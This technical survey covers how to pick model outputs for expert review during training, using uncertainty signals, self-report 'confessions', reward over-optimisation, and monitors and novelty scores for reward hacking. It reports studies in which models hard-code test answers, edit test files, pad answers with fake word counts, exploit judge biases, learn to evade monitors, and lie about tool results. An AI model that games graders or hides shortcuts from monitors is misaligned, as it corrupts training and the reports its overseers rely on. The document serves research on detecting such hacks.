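A fixed confidence threshold can miss most of the errors, even at the end of a run. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on question answering with tools. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence of 80 or above. Experts who reviewed only the answers below 80 would see at most 28% of the errors.

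### Wrong answers that the policy repeats

All the signals based on sampling can miss errors that the policy repeats. If the policy gives the same wrong answer every time, agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is 0, so a review queue sorted by semantic entropy would put that answer last. Althoubi cites a study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 on errors that stayed the same in all 15 samples. The second AUROC was below 0.5 because many right answers varied a little and the repeated errors didn't.

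In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy, which is computed from sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Probes on internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92, so the activations contained information about these errors that the sampled answers didn't reveal.

Reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If four of five wrong answers are "12" and one is "15", 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 60%. For Qwen3 8B on MATH problems, it was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples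 were right fell from 37% to 14%. An expert who reviews only the answers with the lowest agreement will therefore have fewer errors to find, but may miss a larger share of them. Developers who train a policy on its own majority answers also risk reinforcing repeated errors.

Rewording the question catches some errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each missed question in up to 30 other ways and with different instructions and sampling settings. Some errors disappeared under at least one version, which means the model could produce the right answer. Others survived every version, with no expression of doubt. The existing error-detection methods they tested mostly flagged answers in which the model had already expressed doubt, and often missed the persistent errors. About ten rewordings were enough to sort most errors, which is practical for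 a sample of outputs but takes a lot of compute for a whole pool.

### Training that rewards guessing

A policy may also state high confidence because its training rewarded it. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.6, and guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

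OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | No specific answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. A team can easily select questions for expert review by sending the ones gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on. But 54% of the answers it did give were wrong, and its abstentions don't help identify those errors.

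### One wrong step in a long output

Averaging token probabilities can hide a local error. Suppose a 500-token proof has one wrong token with a probability of 0.1, and every other token has a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.985, compared with 0.990 for a proof without the mistake, a gap that ordinary differences in wording would easily hide. The minimum token probability would reveal the mistake, but a harmless choice between two synonyms can produce an equally low minimum. In Bouchard and colleagues' Python tests, the minimum had a much higher AUROC than the geometric mean for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.76 against 0.58), and a slightly lower one for GPT-4o mini.

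A more precise approach is to score each claim separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) samples 25 other outputs for the same prompt, sorts them by whether they imply a given claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of the split across the three groups. If 13 outputs imply the claim and 12 contradict it, the entropy is about 1 bit. If none of the 25 mentions the claim, the entropy is 0, the same as if all of them had confirmed it. An invented detail that appears in only one output would therefore look safe. A team could avoid this by flagging claims that no other output supports, but this would also flag many true but minor details.

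*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes how an early low-confidence choice, such as picking the wrong tool, can lead an agent to a completely wrong result that it is highly confident in. The low confidence at the early step is useful evidence, but the agent's final confidence score doesn't reflect it.

### Open-ended tasks can fill the queue

Like policy entropy, the sampling signals flag prompts with many good answers, such as the request for a cat's name, requests for stories or advice, and programming tasks that allow several designs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) excludes programming problems with several functionally different solutions from its tests, so its results don't apply to them.

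Ranking by entropy can find fewer bad answers than random sampling. Suppose a pool has 700 factual answers, 10% of them bad, and 300 open-ended answers, 2% of them bad. A random sample of 100 would contain 7.6 bad answers on average. If the open-ended prompts have the highest entropy and fill all 100 places in the queue, the expert would find only about two. Ranking the two kinds of prompt separately avoids this. So does using P(True) or stated confidence, because each rates a single answer and doesn't depend on how many others would be acceptable.

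### Reports of the policy's own shortcuts

A policy can also take a shortcut without being uncertain about the text it writes, and developers have started to train models to report shortcuts directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a *confession*, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized in training for admitting a shortcut.

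In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but it printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could mislead a grader. In its confession, it reported that it had missed the word counts.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be 91% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, but 56% if it did so in 10%.

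OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. As the model learned to exploit the grader, its main answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored both. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful report backed by evidence is easier to write than a consistent false one. That is more plausible for a false word count, which a grader can check, than for a faked step in a long research task. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and tested only its own model.

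*Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tunes a model on 770 short conversations in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully reports whether the answer was right. The aim is for the model to also admit to hidden objectives, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the honesty did carry over to them in adversarial tests. *Split Personality Training* instead trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so this training can't change the model's normal behaviour.

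None of this helps with faults that the model can't recognise. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't detected. Suppose 10% of outputs contain a fault, and the model recognises half of those faults and reports nine in ten of the ones it recognises. If it never confesses falsely, every output with a confession has a fault, but an output without one still has about a 6% chance of having a fault. Confessions are therefore better for adding outputs to a review queue than for removing them.

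A policy with a reason to hide its faults is a harder case, and ordinary use of confessions could create that reason. Suppose a team sends experts only the outputs with confessions and trains the policy on their verdicts. Only the faults that the policy reports would then lower its reward. Training would gradually remove those faults and leave the rest, and the falling number of confessions would look like progress. The team can detect this by having experts review a random sample of outputs without confessions and tracking how many contain faults.

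## Reviewing the outputs with the highest reward

A confession reveals only the faults that the policy recognises. Reviewers can also check the outputs with the highest reward, which training pushes the policy to produce. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers, or training a policy on their rewards, favours good answers but also answers that the grader overrates.

### Why errors collect at the top

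Suppose an output's reward is the sum of its true quality and an error, $r = q + e$, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the output with the highest reward out of 1,000 has an expected reward of about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of that reward, 2.3, is error. An output drawn at random has an expected error of zero.

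In this example, the reward overrates about 2.3% of all outputs by more than 2 points. Among outputs with a reward of 4.6, it overrates 66% by that much, but fewer than 0.1% are worse than average. Reviewing the outputs with the highest reward would therefore uncover many mistakes in the reward but very few bad answers.

The example depends on the normal distribution, which makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the grader scores 99% of outputs exactly, but the other 1% contain a phrase that adds 10 points to their score. The error's variance is still about 1. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, about ten contain the phrase, and they take the top ten places. Their average quality is no better than that of random outputs, and it is lower if the phrase makes answers worse. An expert who reads the top ten outputs finds every exploit, which is a lift of 100 over random selection.

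*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this contrast for a policy that is rewarded for its outputs and penalised for drifting from its starting point. If the reward's error is independent of quality and has light tails, the best policy under the penalty improves in quality, and the improvement can be made arbitrarily large. If the error has heavy tails, so that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while their quality barely changes. Under some further conditions, the same holds for selecting outputs with a high reward.

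### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before this kind of error outweighs the gains. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They then optimised against the proxy, either by training a policy on it or by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward (*best-of-n*).

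The gold reward rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{training}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d=2.5$ with a gold reward of 1.25, and at $d=5$ the whole gain is gone. Larger policies performed better and gained less from optimisation. But the proxy overstated their gold reward by a similar amount, and they peaked at a similar distance. In an online summary with the same title, the researchers add that a penalty on drift did not change the gold reward that a policy reached at a given distance.

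Later work defines over-optimisation as the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods without a reward model, such as DPO. It adds that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs but found no explicit law for its effect. A team therefore can't use their curves to predict how much further it can train after buying another 1,000 expert labels.

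A real project has no gold model. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training from human feedback, describes the usual pattern in its lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline. Expert verdicts can show where the peak is, but only if the team draws the outputs at random from each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). Verdicts on the top-scoring outputs can't show how quality changes across checkpoints, but they help explain why it declines.

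### Reading the top of a batch

Preference pairs determine only how rewards compare within a prompt, so a team should compare each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers with rewards of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, and another has answers with rewards of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Ranking by raw reward puts the 5.0 answer first, although it is only 0.1 above its prompt's average. The 4.0 answer is more suspicious because it is 2.0 above its prompt's average.

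Scoring the top outputs again before an expert reads them helps separate the grader's noise from its bias. If half of the error variance in the first example is noise that changes each time the grader runs, then noise accounts for 1.15 of the 2.3 points of error in the top output. A second run removes that part on average. The remaining error is bias, which a policy can learn to exploit, so the expert should spend their time on it.

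Comparing outputs with those from an earlier checkpoint can reveal a habit that looks harmless in any single answer. In Eisenstein and colleagues' study, for example, lists became more common. An expert might see nothing wrong with one list, but comparing 50 top-scoring answers from the start of training with 50 recent ones would show the change.

A team can also look for outputs with a high training reward and a low score on a measure that plays no part in training, such as an AI judge from another company or a longer set of tests. Call this second score $s = q + e'$, where $e'$ is a new error with variance 1, independent of the others. For the top output of 1,000, the expected values are:

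| Ranking by | Expected error in the training reward | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, $r$ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gap, $r-s$ | 2.3 | 0 |
| $2r-s$ | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Selecting outputs by the gap finds errors as large as selecting by the reward does, but in outputs of ordinary quality. The gap is therefore better for catching bad answers that earned a high reward. Under these assumptions, $2r-s$ is the best predictor of the error itself. The expected error found by the gap falls to 1.6 if the two errors correlate at 0.5, and to zero if they are identical. A second reward model fine-tuned on the same preference pairs is thus a poor choice. The measure also stops being independent once developers add it to the training reward.

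### Shortcuts in rubric-based training

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which an AI judge scores outputs against written criteria (a rubric). They added known biases to the judging so they could watch a policy discover them. One AI judge scored each output normally, and another gave a bonus of 0.5 if the output had a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed three-part structure, a friendly closing or self-praise. They trained the policy, Qwen3 4B, on the sum of the two scores and recorded each score separately.

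In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of the hacking to the first step with both a large gap between the biased and normal scores and a high share of top-scoring outputs containing the planted feature. That step ranged from 68 to 478. The feature usually became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps, so a team that reads outputs only occasionally may find it already dominant.

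Features that were more common in good answers spread first. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones at the start (an odds ratio of 1.09), and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers (0.53), and hacking began at step 478. This is a problem for expert reviewers, because the first shortcuts to spread also look most like good work.

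The damage could be large. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

The researchers then built an agent to find the starting step using only the prompts, outputs, rubrics and combined scores. It missed none of the six runs, its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, and it cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed three of the six runs, even when it also saw the scores. Small samples are probably part of the reason, since a feature present in 20% of outputs is absent from a sample of three about half the time. Wang, Hao and colleagues put more weight on the need to compare outputs over time, because a single answer with a friendly closing looks normal.

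They advise human auditors to name a suspected shortcut, measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, find the stretch where it rises, and read outputs from that stretch closely, rather than inspect only the latest high-scoring outputs. In one development run, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the shortcut but dated its start to step 631 instead of 116. A team that relied on that date and went back to a checkpoint from step 600 would have kept most of the damage.

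This method has been shown to work mainly on shortcuts that leave visible traces, such as repeated words and templates. Wang, Hao and colleagues say that subtler hacks may need closer comparison of meaning, outside evaluation or human review. To check human judgment, five of the authors labelled 120 outputs, and any two gave the same label 85% of the time. This task was easier than a real audit because they had been told which shortcut to look for.

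### When every success has the same reward

Rewards for code or mathematics are often pass or fail. If 6,000 of 10,000 attempts pass, all 6,000 tie for the highest reward, so the team can't use reward to choose which 100 an expert should review. They need another way to rank the attempts, such as a judge's rating of how suspicious each one is, its result on a hidden test, or how unusual it is.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) combined several such signals in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with the test script and test cases in a folder the agents could edit. They held back up to ten more test cases for each problem. They sent a solution to a human reviewer if any of five AI judges flagged it, if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, or if the agent had changed the test files. In all, they reviewed 27 problems.

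On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 gave three hard-coded answers, Codex with GPT-5 gave one and Gemini CLI gave none. Claude also gave 30 heuristic solutions, which work for many inputs without solving the problem. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers, and Codex hard-coded answers to four of them, Claude to three and Gemini to two. Problems whose tests reject valid answers are therefore a good place to look for hacks.

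Hidden tests were a weak filter. Claude's hard-coded and heuristic solutions on the clear problems came to 33. The breakdown in the study shows what the tests did with them:

| Result on the tests | Hard-coded | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests, visible and hidden | 0 | 3 |
| Passed the visible tests, failed a hidden one | 1 | 3 |
| Failed a visible test | 2 | 24 |

The hidden tests flagged four of the 33, along with two legitimate solutions. Most of the others had already failed a visible test, so a reviewer who starts from the solutions that pass everything would miss them. That matters less if the review is only meant to find behavior that training reinforces, since a failed hack gets no reward under a pass/fail scheme, but it is still evidence of the policy's tendency to hack.

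AI judges did better. Human reviewers confirmed 12 hacks among 308 solutions from Codex and Claude. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the nine flawed problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms, though the researchers consider most of these errors debatable. Twelve hacks are too few to tell the leading judges apart. Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked unflagged solutions, so a hack that fooled all five judges and passed the hidden tests would probably not appear in these figures.

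### Labelling groups instead of single attempts

Another way to break the tie is to sort the successful attempts into groups and have an expert judge a few from each. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, built the groups from the policy's internal computations:

1. For each answer, they computed its *gradient*, the change in the weights that would make the policy more likely to write that answer again. To save time, they used only small added parts of five layers.
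2. They compressed each gradient into a short vector, the fingerprint.
3. An algorithm split the fingerprints into two groups.
4. An expert read the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decided which group was hacking.
5. Every other answer received a score based on how close it lay to each centre.

Thirty-two reviews thus labelled a pool of up to 2,297 answers. In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert.

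The policies had learned to use leaked answers in mathematics and code, and to guess on multiple-choice logic questions. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and capture rate. On logic and code, fingerprints scored about 80%, compared with about 60% for an earlier method that cuts the reasoning short to see how soon the policy can give the rewarded answer. A monitor that reads the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code. F1 scores can mislead, because flagging every answer scores 67% when half the answers are hacks.

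The fingerprints worked best while hacking was still spreading. In mathematics, their score dropped once hacks made up more than 90% of the answers, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. Early review is also more useful because the team can still stop the run.

Filtering out the suspected hacks and training on the rest brought a moderate improvement. A small policy trained on mathematics with leaked answers solved 5.7% of problems honestly, compared with 48.4% without the leak. The researchers stopped a run early, at 30.5%, and trained further on selected correct answers. Selecting the answers at random raised the figure to 32.0%, and selecting them with fingerprints raised it to 37.1%.

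### Failed attempts and evasive policies

An agent that deletes a failing test has cheated even if another test still fails. To test whether such failed attempts should count, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, trained monitors on 133,009 coding attempts by Qwen3 8B. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained to recognise only successful exploits ranked attempted shortcuts with an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.65, while those trained on all shortcuts reached 0.96 to 0.998. The best monitor overall, which combines the agent's internal activations with features of its final files, averaged 0.997. Expert labels for a monitor should therefore include failed attempts, which reviewers miss if they look only at the highest-reward outputs.

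Jiang and colleagues also used a monitor's score as a penalty during training. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor stayed accurate as the policy changed.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had much less success with ready-made monitors. They trained Qwen3 4B on coding problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalised it when a probe or an AI judge detected a hack. In most of the ten runs per monitor, the policy still learned to hack in ways the monitor missed. They also tested artificial monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made mistakes at random. These suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. A policy can learn which hacks a real monitor overlooks,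 but it can't learn to predict random mistakes.

The two studies' results may differ because their monitors were trained on different data. Jiang and colleagues' monitor was trained on a large collection of attempts by the same model on the same kind of task. Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on other tasks, but a probe trained on hacks from their own coding environment did suppress hacking. High accuracy before training is weak evidence that a monitor will work during training.

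Reviewing high-reward outputs can also reveal hacks that the monitor misses. Penalizing the outputs that the monitor flags lowers their rank, so the outputs left at the top are ones it did not flag. The monitor missed any hack that an expert finds there, and the policy is being rewarded for it.

### How one laboratory reviews training episodes

Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, describes its review process in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its main training run with pass/fail and similar rewards produced over 100 million *episodes*, or complete attempts at a task, in four weeks. An expert who read 1,000 episodes would see about one in 100,000, so AI judges do most of the review.

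For software tasks, Reflection tests the submitted code in a separate environment, so changes the agent made to its own environment don't carry over. An AI judge then examines the code and tests for each passing submission, and any submission it classifies as a hack gets no reward. The system can also be set to fail an episode if the judge doesn't respond after several tries, so that unreviewed passes don't earn a reward.

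Reflection also reviews episodes in groups. It looks for identical or nearly identical submissions with different grades, which reveal a grading fault without anyone having to judge the code. Some judges examine tasks that no attempt solved, to see whether the task is hard or broken, and others check whether successful attempts exploited gaps in the tests. For command-line tasks, the company had an adversarial agent try to earn full reward with an incorrect solution, and removed every task where it succeeded. Human experts checked how well the automated quality checks on those tasks worked.

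Such group comparisons are valuable because errors that a judge misses are hard to find one by one. Suppose 50 million episodes pass, 1% of them are hacks, and the judge catches 95% of these. About 25,000 hacks still earn a reward, but they make up only 0.05% of the passes. An expert who read 1,000 random passes would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

### When the expert makes the same mistake

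Experts may approve outputs that a reward model overrates, because the model learns from human judgments and can pick up human biases, such as a preference for long, confident answers.

Suppose in the first example that the expert shares half of the error variance. The best of 1,000 outputs still has an expected reward of 4.6 and a quality of 2.3, but the expert rates it at about 3.4 and detects only half of the error. If the team uses these reviews to remove every error the expert can see, the quality of the best of 1,000 outputs rises to 2.6. Its remaining error is 1.3 points, slightly more than the 1.15 shared points before the correction, and the expert sees none of it. Review has improved the policy, but the expert's approval is now no evidence about the remaining error.

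Wang, Hao and colleagues trained one policy with a bonus for self-praise and one without. On a strict test of instruction following, the policy trained with the bonus scored lower, at 23.7 against 33.3. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that this evaluator has similar preferences to the biased judge.

Choosing an expert reviewer can help catch mistakes that a user would miss. In one of Wong and colleagues' environments, patients ask medical questions and suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half of the time, and the policy can earn a partial reward by agreeing with it. A patient may well like that answer even when the diagnosis is wrong, but a physician can recognise the mistake. Experts need more than the text when it hides the shortcut. In Wang, Pham and colleagues' mathematics task, the policy took the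 answer from a disguised hint and wrote plausible reasoning to match. The researchers exposed this by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the policy's answer was still right. Experts who can rerun the policy on a changed prompt can do the same check, which gives them evidence that the grader did not have.

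## Novelty: reviewing outputs unlike those already seen

A novelty score measures how far an output lies from those that reviewers have already labelled, or from a model's training data. Because it ignores reward, it can bring up strange outputs with ordinary rewards, which a queue sorted by reward never does. Sorting by novelty makes sense if graders make more mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, because an expert's verdict is then more useful on those outputs.

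### Scoring how unfamiliar an output is

Most novelty scores use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The simplest score is the distance from a new output's embedding, $z$, to the nearest embedding of a labelled output.

The *Mahalanobis distance* compares $z$ with a summary of all the familiar outputs, namely their average embedding $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction:

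$$D(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Suppose two numbers, length and formality, describe each output and vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. An output 2 units longer than average has a distance of $2^2/4=1$. An output 2 units more formal than average has a distance of $2^2/0.25=16$, because familiar outputs vary much less in formality than in length. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used this distance to detect images unlike a classifier's training data.

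The formula assumes that the familiar outputs form a single cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the internal features of text generators often form several. If labelled outputs lie at −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6 on a line, their average is 0 and their variance is about 26. A new output at 0 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, although the nearest labelled output is 4 units away. A new output at 7 has a larger squared distance, 1.9, although the nearest labelled output is only 1 unit away.

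Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, subtract an output's distance to a broad sample of web text from its distance to the familiar data. The difference shows whether the output is closer to the familiar data than to text in general. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that a similar relative distance separated harmful requests from ordinary ones better than the plain distance did, for every model size and layer tested.

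*Perplexity*, which can be computed without an embedding, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. A text whose tokens all get a probability of 0.1 therefore has a perplexity of 10.

A team can also group outputs into clusters and flag any cluster that contains no labelled output. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, describes a typical method for clustering the errors it found. The software embeds a description of each error, reduces the embeddings to 15 dimensions, and looks for dense groups of at least ten errors, leaving isolated errors unassigned. A language model then reads the 20 errors nearest each cluster's centre and names the cluster.

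### Choosing a batch that leaves no gaps

Ranking by novelty can fill a batch with near-copies, because similar outputs far from every label all score high. *Core-set* selection chooses the batch as a whole. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) derives an upper bound on the training loss and shows that minimising it amounts to solving

$$\min_{S:\,|S|\le b}\ \max_i\ \min_{j\in S\cup L}\ \Delta(x_i,x_j)$$

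where $L$ is the set of labelled items, $S$ is the new batch, $b$ is the budget and $\Delta$ is distance. The best batch makes the largest distance from any item to its nearest label as small as possible. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the item farthest from every label and every earlier pick, and its largest remaining distance is at most twice the optimum.

Suppose one label lies at 0, the pool lies at 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 29 and 30, and the budget is two reviews. Ranking by novelty picks 30 and 29, so the item at 12 is still 12 units from the nearest label. The greedy algorithm picks 30 and then 12, which leaves every item within 2 units of a label.

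If the pool also contained a garbled output at 500, the greedy algorithm would pick it first. The algorithm in the 2017 paper can therefore leave a fixed number of outliers uncovered.

### New but right, familiar but wrong

Novelty measures how much an output's text differs from that of outputs already labelled. Novel outputs are often harder for the grader to label correctly, but not always. For example, a correct answer in Swahili gets a high novelty score if the labelled outputs are all in English, even if the grader judges it accurately.

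In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran this test with a *guard model*, a classifier that predicts whether a conversation is unsafe. Alone, it flagged none of 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model and a Mahalanobis score together flagged 98.4% of them. The test doesn't show that the guard model would recognise harmful conversations in Swahili.

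A fabricated citation with plausible authors, a real journal and a recent year gets a low novelty score, because it lies close to thousands of genuine citations in any embedding. An expert can expose it in a minute by looking it up. More labels wouldn't help a grader that can't look anything up, because the text doesn't show whether the next cited paper exists.

One of Feng and colleagues' test sets comes close to this. In it, an assistant lies about a function call, for example by telling the user that the call succeeded when it returned an error. Nearly every token in such a conversation looks ordinary, and averaging perplexity over the conversation hides the few that don't. The guard model caught 0.6% of these lies on its own and 0.1% with perplexity added.

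### Reward models away from their training data

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, then with the texts translated into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the summaries translated and 64.4% with both translated. Machine translation may have blurred the differences between summaries, so unfamiliarity might not explain the whole drop.

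They also replaced, inserted or deleted words in the summaries at random. With a few changes, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, but with many, its confidence fell too. So it was most overconfident on mildly unfamiliar summaries, while a queue sorted by novelty starts with the most unfamiliar ones.

A change of policy can have a similar effect. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the implicit reward models from DPO lose up to 7% in accuracy on answers written by a different policy. Reward models also score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on the original RewardBench, but this is weaker evidence because the newer benchmark was designed to be harder.

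McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show how a learned reward can fail in regions without labels. They learned a reward from simulated preferences while training one agent, then froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In a small world with two rooms, the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left it, so the comparisons gave little information about the outer room, and some reward networks assigned spuriously high rewards there. Many new agents earned almost no true reward. In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer between comparisons improved that agent but made the new ones worse, probably because the comparisons then covered mostly good behaviour.

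### How well distance predicts the errors

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a distance from the reward model itself. Let $e$ be the embedding in its last layer. Under strong assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, the error in the reward is at most a constant plus a multiple of

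$$\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_ie_i^\top$$

where the sum covers every answer in the training pairs and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda=1$, an embedding of length 1 scores 0.1 if 99 training answers point in the same direction, and 1 if none do. The formula closely resembles the variance of the predicted reward gap that measured ignorance earlier, so here novelty and ignorance nearly coincide.

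Zhang and colleagues compared the score with the reward model's actual error, measured as the gap between its rewards and those of a larger reward model used in place of people. During policy training, the score rose as this gap grew, and it tracked the gap better than the disagreement among three smaller reward models did. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the score to choose which data to label, but didn't test this.

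Distance is much better at telling kinds of text apart than at finding the bad outputs within one kind. Ren and colleagues trained a summariser on BBC news and had people rate its summaries of BBC articles, other news, Reddit posts and dialogues. Their rank correlations imply that, between two BBC summaries, the one with the smaller relative distance was better only about 53% of the time. Across all four sources, the figure was 69%. With perplexity, the figures were 63% for the BBC summaries and 65% across all four sources. Adding the two rankings gave 71% across all four.

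### Detection rates and false alarms

Ren and colleagues also measured how well each score recognises unfamiliar text. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.96, while perplexity had 0.42, worse than guessing. The model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", and models can assign quite high probability to fluent boilerplate they wrote themselves. In translation, none of the scores they tested recognised legal texts, with AUROCs of about 0.51 or less. The legal texts shared many words with the training data and the translation model handled them well, so missing them did little harm.

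LeVine and colleagues got worse results with a score computed from the two rewards in a pair, $-\ln(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. Catching 95% of the translated pairs meant also flagging between 60% and 72% of the English ones. This may be partly because each prompt's rewards carry an arbitrary offset.

Feng and colleagues tested a setting closer to a review queue. They trained the guard model on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about tools. They then added novelty scores to the guard model's output and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar, harmless conversations. They computed perplexity with a separate model trained on harmless conversations, which may be why it worked better than Ren and colleagues' version. The table shows results for a model with 9 billion parameters.

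| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the familiar data | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The gains varied by type of failure. The Mahalanobis distance raised detection of jailbreaks from 46% to 65%, but raised detection of insecure code only from 0% to 1.8%.

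The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar conversations. Suppose a pool holds 9,600 familiar harmless conversations, 300 harmless ones in Swahili and 100 unfamiliar failures spread evenly over the seven types. The guard model alone flags about 135 conversations, 39 of them failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raises this to about 436, 45 of them failures, so the expert reads 301 more conversations to find six more failures. After the team adds 20 Swahili conversations, the number flagged falls to about 164, still with 45 failures. A few expert verdicts can therefore clear a large group of unusual but harmless conversations if they resemble one another. A pool with hundreds of unrelated kinds would need verdicts on each kind.

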